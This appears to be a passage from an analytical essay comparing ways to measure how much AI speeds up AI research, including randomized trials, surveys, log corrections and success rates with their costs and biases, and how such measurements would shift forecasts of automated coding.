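A larger trial reduces the effect of chance, but halving the width of a confidence interval takes about four times as many tasks, because the width shrinks with the square root of the amount of data. METR's first trial had 246 tasks of about two hours each, and its confidence interval extended about 15% either side of the estimate. At $150 an hour, the pay for those tasks was roughly $74,000. Halving the interval would have taken 984 tasks and about $295,000.

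If a trial of the original size found an uplift of 2x, its interval would run from about 1.7x to 2.3x. With an exponent of 0.55, that implies an R&D speedup between 1.34x and 1.59x. Four times the data would narrow the range to between 1.40x and 1.53x, which would barely change a forecast. If developers withheld the tasks where AI helps most, and the trial found 1.2x when the truth was 2x, the implied R&D speedup would be 1.11x instead of 1.46x. More data would only narrow the interval around the wrong number. The extra $221,000 for the larger trial would be better spent on getting developers to submit all their tasks.

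Random error is a bigger problem for direct measurements of a company's pace of progress. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the company reaches it when progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but not on its assessment, thinks it already has. METR's interval for the pace runs from 1.5x to 2.8x, so the true value could be below or above 2x. Halving the interval's width would take about four times as many comparable model scores, and Anthropic can't train models just to provide them.

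### Nine designs compared

METR has listed six replacements for its trial, and its survey and forecasting note suggest others. The table compares these designs by the input each one estimates. The costs are rough calculations that cover only payments to participants.

| Design | What it estimates | Likely bias | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomizing tasks | Coding speed on submitted tasks | Too low, because developers withhold tasks that suit AI | $74,000 for 246 tasks |
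| Randomizing people | Total output, including changes in what people work on | Too low if heavy users refuse | Many more participants |
| Fixed tasks | Coding speed and, if repeated, its trend | Often too high, because such tasks tend to be small and clear | Low after the first round |
| Short trials at higher pay | Coding speed on nearly all of a week's work | Too high if people are out of practice without AI | $400,000 for 50 people at $200 an hour |
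| New models against older ones | Trend in coding speed | Small, but errors add up over several comparisons | Low |
| Surveys of managers | Uplift in value | Unknown, probably too high | About $50,000 for 350 people |
| Paying people to give up AI for a month | What AI is worth to the person or employer | Too low for employees, who get little of the benefit | About $4,000 a person |
| Logs checked against a trial | Coding speed on real work, and its trend | Too high before the correction | Low once the trial exists |
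| Unaided success rates | Share of tasks AI can do, and full task cost | Too high if some attempts are missing | Low for an AI company |

### Trials with a no-AI group

When researchers randomize people instead of tasks, differences between developers no longer cancel out. If a developer typically produced twice or half as much as the average, a trial would need about 300 developers to match the precision of METR's first trial, which had 16. About 110 would be enough if records of earlier output predicted later output with a correlation of 0.8. But the trial would capture changes that task-level trials miss, such as people choosing more ambitious work. METR expects this design to worsen the refusal problem, because a participant might have to do without AI on everything.

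METR's idea of short, intensive trials deals with refusal more directly. A developer may turn down half a year of doing every second task by hand but accept one week of working entirely by hand for good pay. A strict version would have developers submit everything they do that week, so they couldn't withhold any tasks. Paying 50 people $200 an hour for 40 hours would cost $400,000, which is about what the agents of 170 typical OpenAI researchers use in inference in a day at public prices. But a week is too short for large projects, and people who have worked with agents for a year may be slower by hand than they used to be. Such a trial would correctly measure how much a company would lose if it switched AI off tomorrow, but it would overstate how much AI has added.

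Delaying a trial that has a no-AI group makes it more expensive. If AI doubles a person's speed, two-thirds of the paid hours in a balanced trial go to the tasks done without AI. At a tenfold speedup, that share is 91%. METR mentions this as a reason to expect costs to rise.

With fixed tasks, researchers need to do the slow half of the study, timing skilled people without AI, only once. They can keep the tasks secret so that AI developers can't train on them, then have new participants do them with each better model that appears. From the change between rounds, researchers could estimate the doubling time, D, which matters most in the table of dates. The result of any single round would be less trustworthy, because a task that a newcomer can start within an hour requires little of the unwritten knowledge that slowed AI down in METR's first trial.

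### New models against older ones

Developers who refuse to work without AI may agree to work with last year's model. Researchers can then randomly assign each task to the newest model or an older one and compare how long the tasks take. If both models run in the same program, participants may not know which one they are using, so their expectations affect the result less. Kwa suggests using such comparisons to estimate how quickly capability turns into automation. He also suggests giving an older model the work that people now give the newer one and counting how often it fails.

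The result is a ratio of two uplifts, though, and forecasts require the gain above 1x. Suppose a new model makes people 1.25 times as fast as the model from six months before. If the old model gave a 2x speedup over no AI, the new one gives 2.5x, so the gain has grown from 1 to 1.5 and doubles every ten months at that rate. If the old model gave only 1.2x, the new one gives 1.5x, so the gain has grown from 0.2 to 0.5, a doubling every four and a half months. The same trial therefore fits either a slow forecast or a fast one until somebody also measures one of the models against no AI.

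Errors also add up when researchers link several comparisons. If each comparison has an interval of 15% either way and the errors are independent, linking four gives an interval of about 30% either way. Comparing against work done without AI every year or so would keep the error from building up.

### What AI is worth to people and employers

METR's main advice to companies that survey their staff is to ask about value instead of speed, and to define value carefully. It also recommends asking managers, or staff who study productivity, instead of the people who do the work. Managers see what a team delivers and already decide how much to spend on AI, so METR expects more grounded answers from them. That expectation is reasonable but untested, and a manager who has told the board that AI doubled output has an incentive to believe it.

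METR also wants larger samples. Anthropic's surveys for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 had fewer than 20 respondents each, and its survey for Mythos polled 130 people on Slack. A larger sample can't correct an error that respondents share, but surveying the same people again can expose it. METR's respondents expected an uplift in value of 2.5x by March 2027. If they report 2x again at that point while calling their new tools far better, their answers probably reflect impressions more than output.

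METR now suggests paying some respondents to go without AI for a month, which would be a stricter test than questions about giving up salary. In economists' standard procedure, each participant names the lowest payment they would accept for a month without AI, and the researcher then draws a price at random. Anyone who asked for less than that price receives it and loses access. Participants do best by answering honestly, because naming a higher figure can only lose them a deal they wanted.

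This also creates a small randomized trial. Among people who asked for $3,000, who works without AI is random, so the researcher can compare what the two groups deliver. People who ask for $20,000 will rarely lose access, but the researcher still learns how much they value AI, unlike with people who refuse to join a trial. METR's median respondent would have given up 29% of a month's pay, or $4,350 on a salary of $15,000 a month.

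Most of the gain goes to employers, so METR also suggests asking them how much they would have to be paid to give up a researcher's access to AI. An employer who believes that AI doubles a researcher's value should ask for at least half the value of what the researcher now produces.

### Logs checked against a trial

The time savings factors that METR calculated from its own logs had a bias of unknown size. A trial could measure it. Researchers would apply the log method to tasks that developers did by hand in a trial, where the true time is known:

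1. Developers do a random half of their tasks without AI and record the time.
2. A language model estimates the no-AI time of the same tasks from the finished code.
3. Researchers divide the estimated times by the recorded ones.
4. They divide the factors from ordinary logs by the result.

If the model estimates three hours for tasks that took two, a factor of 4x in the logs becomes 2.7x after correction. The correction is valid only for work that resembles the trial's tasks, because the model may misjudge the withheld tasks by a different amount. Kwa proposes a similar method, in which researchers calibrate a model on tasks of known length and then use it to judge success and difficulty in records of real work.

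The correction could also improve studies of public code, such as Epoch AI's analysis of the Codex repository, which any group could repeat on other projects. With a correction factor from a trial of open-source developers and a record of working hours, outsiders could track the trend quarterly without inside access to any company.

### Success rates with every attempt counted

OpenAI's unaided success rates come closest to measuring Kwa's f, but they leave out tasks whose outcome is uncertain. If, hypothetically, a fifth of all attempts were uncertain, the 46% success rate on two- to four-hour tasks would fall to 37% if all of those attempts had failed and rise to 57% if all had succeeded. Researchers could estimate the true rate by having people check a random sample of the uncertain cases.

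The other missing number is the share of work that researchers delegate at all:

share of all tasks AI completes alone = share delegated × success rate

If researchers delegate 40% of their two- to four-hour tasks and 46% of those succeed, AI completes 18% of them alone. If they delegate 80% at the same success rate, it completes 37%. In Kwa's model, those shares correspond to uplifts of 1.23x and 1.58x. An AI company could estimate the share AI is able to complete by giving agents a random sample of all its research tasks, including those that nobody would normally delegate. To get the full cost of tasks of each length, it should also record the minutes people spend on instructions, review and repair, and the inference cost of the failures. Repeating the measurement with each new model would show whether the cost of long tasks is falling or AI is only becoming able to complete them.

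### How much computing power limits research

The studies so far provide almost no evidence about the labor exponent. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports what five current or former researchers at leading AI companies expected if 30 AI copies replaced each employee and each copy thought 30 times as fast, which would be 900 times as much mental work. They guessed that AI progress would be 2 to 20 times as fast. Most named the time experiments take to run as the main limit, and one said a backlog of experiments was already waiting for chips.

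Applying Greenblatt's exponent to the thirtyfold speed alone gives 6.5x, which is within the range of their answers. If the 30 copies counted as much as the speed, the formula would give 42x, more than any of them expected. The answers therefore fit the exponent only if additional researchers help much less than faster ones. Kwa's forecasting model makes the same distinction. It treats AI uplift as extra researchers and gives labor only 12% to 35% of the weight.

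The interviews took place in March 2024, before coding agents were useful, and the five researchers came from the interviewers' own network. Repeating the interviews with researchers who use agents every day would cost little and be much more informative. The most useful questions in the original script were about one project the researcher had actually done, how much faster it would have gone, and what would have stopped it from going even faster. Several researchers also said that coding time limits small experiments and computing power limits large ones, though some techniques work only at large scale. A company could check this in its records by comparing how long experiments of each size are delayed by coding and by a lack of available chips.

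Spending gives another estimate of labor's share of the weight. If the exponents are fixed and a company divides its research budget well, that share equals the fraction of the budget spent on staff. Kwa's range of 12% to 35% corresponds to spending $7.30 to $1.90 on computing for every dollar of research salaries. A staff share that stayed constant while computing got cheaper would support fixed exponents. A company could also measure the weights directly by randomly giving some teams more chips and others more agents, then comparing their results.

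The recent acceleration is some evidence about whether computing power limits AI progress. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that a speedup of about 2x from additional labor rules out a strict limit at present. Davidson still considers it plausible that the limit appears later, and therefore moved further toward expecting early automation than toward expecting progress to keep accelerating after automation. According to Lorica, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

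### What companies could publish

AI companies already hold much of this information. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) proposed 14 measurements and judged how much work each would take. They think companies could fairly easily report how many researchers they have, how they divide computing power between uses, and how they split spending between labor and capital. They expect tracking how researchers spend their time to take somewhat more effort, and randomized comparisons of people with and without AI to take much more. They suggest that outside groups build the time-tracking software.

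Comparing the share of time researchers spent coding before and after AI would also show how easily code and other work substitute for each other. If researchers at Anthropic still spend about half their time coding, the Cobb-Douglas estimate is roughly right. If they now spend only a fifth of it, the two are poor substitutes, and forecasts for the years when coding is 20 times as fast should be much lower.

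Companies could also report code output adjusted for quality. They could estimate quality inexpensively by sampling code from before and after AI and having a model delete as many lines as it can without changing what the code does. If human code shrinks by 10% and AI code by half, a line of AI code is worth a little over half a line of human code. Companies could also report research code separately from product code. With these numbers, readers could tell whether the eightfold growth in code output at Anthropic implies a researcher uplift near 2.8x or below 2x.

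Companies will not publish all of this, because some of it would help competitors. When Anthropic redacted the assessment of its pace for that reason, METR kept the right to disclose whether its findings depended on the redacted material. Chan and colleagues suggest that companies report sensitive figures to governments in confidence, and that governments publish industry-wide totals. These totals would show the trend without revealing which company is ahead.

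### A combination, and what would move a forecast

No single design measures all of the level of uplift, its trend, and the limits on progress. A workable combination would start with a short, well-paid trial inside an AI company, in which researchers submit a full week of work and one group works without AI. The company would also use the trial's results to correct its logs. At each major release, it would randomly assign staff to the new model or the previous one. Once a quarter, it would report time shares, the division of computing power, and unaided success rates on a random sample of tasks. The trial should come early, because next year the no-AI group will be more expensive and harder to recruit.

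The August version of the uplift forecast can serve as the example. It started at 2x and expected the gain to double every five months, so coding uplift should reach 5x in June 2027. The table shows how a measurement in that month would change the date:

| Coding uplift measured in June 2027 | Implied doubling time | Automated Coder |
|---|---|---|
| 3x | 10 months | early 2030 |
| 5x | 5 months | May 2028 |
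| 8x | 3.6 months | November 2027 |

A trial the size of METR's first one could distinguish these results, because an interval of ±15% around 3x doesn't reach 5x. But the dates depend on the starting value. If the true uplift in August 2026 was 1.5x, then 3x in June 2027 means two doublings in ten months, and Automated Coder arrives in October 2028 rather than 2030. The November forecasts, in which AI replaces researchers as well as programmers in 2027, require growth at least as fast as in the last row.

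Coding uplift could also rise as predicted while the company's overall pace stays near 1.7x. That would suggest that computing power or research taste had become the limit, and forecasters should predict a later date for fully automated research, even if coding is on schedule. If the overall pace also rises, and agents begin to succeed on randomly chosen research tasks as often as on delegated ones, the forecasts for 2027 would become much more credible.
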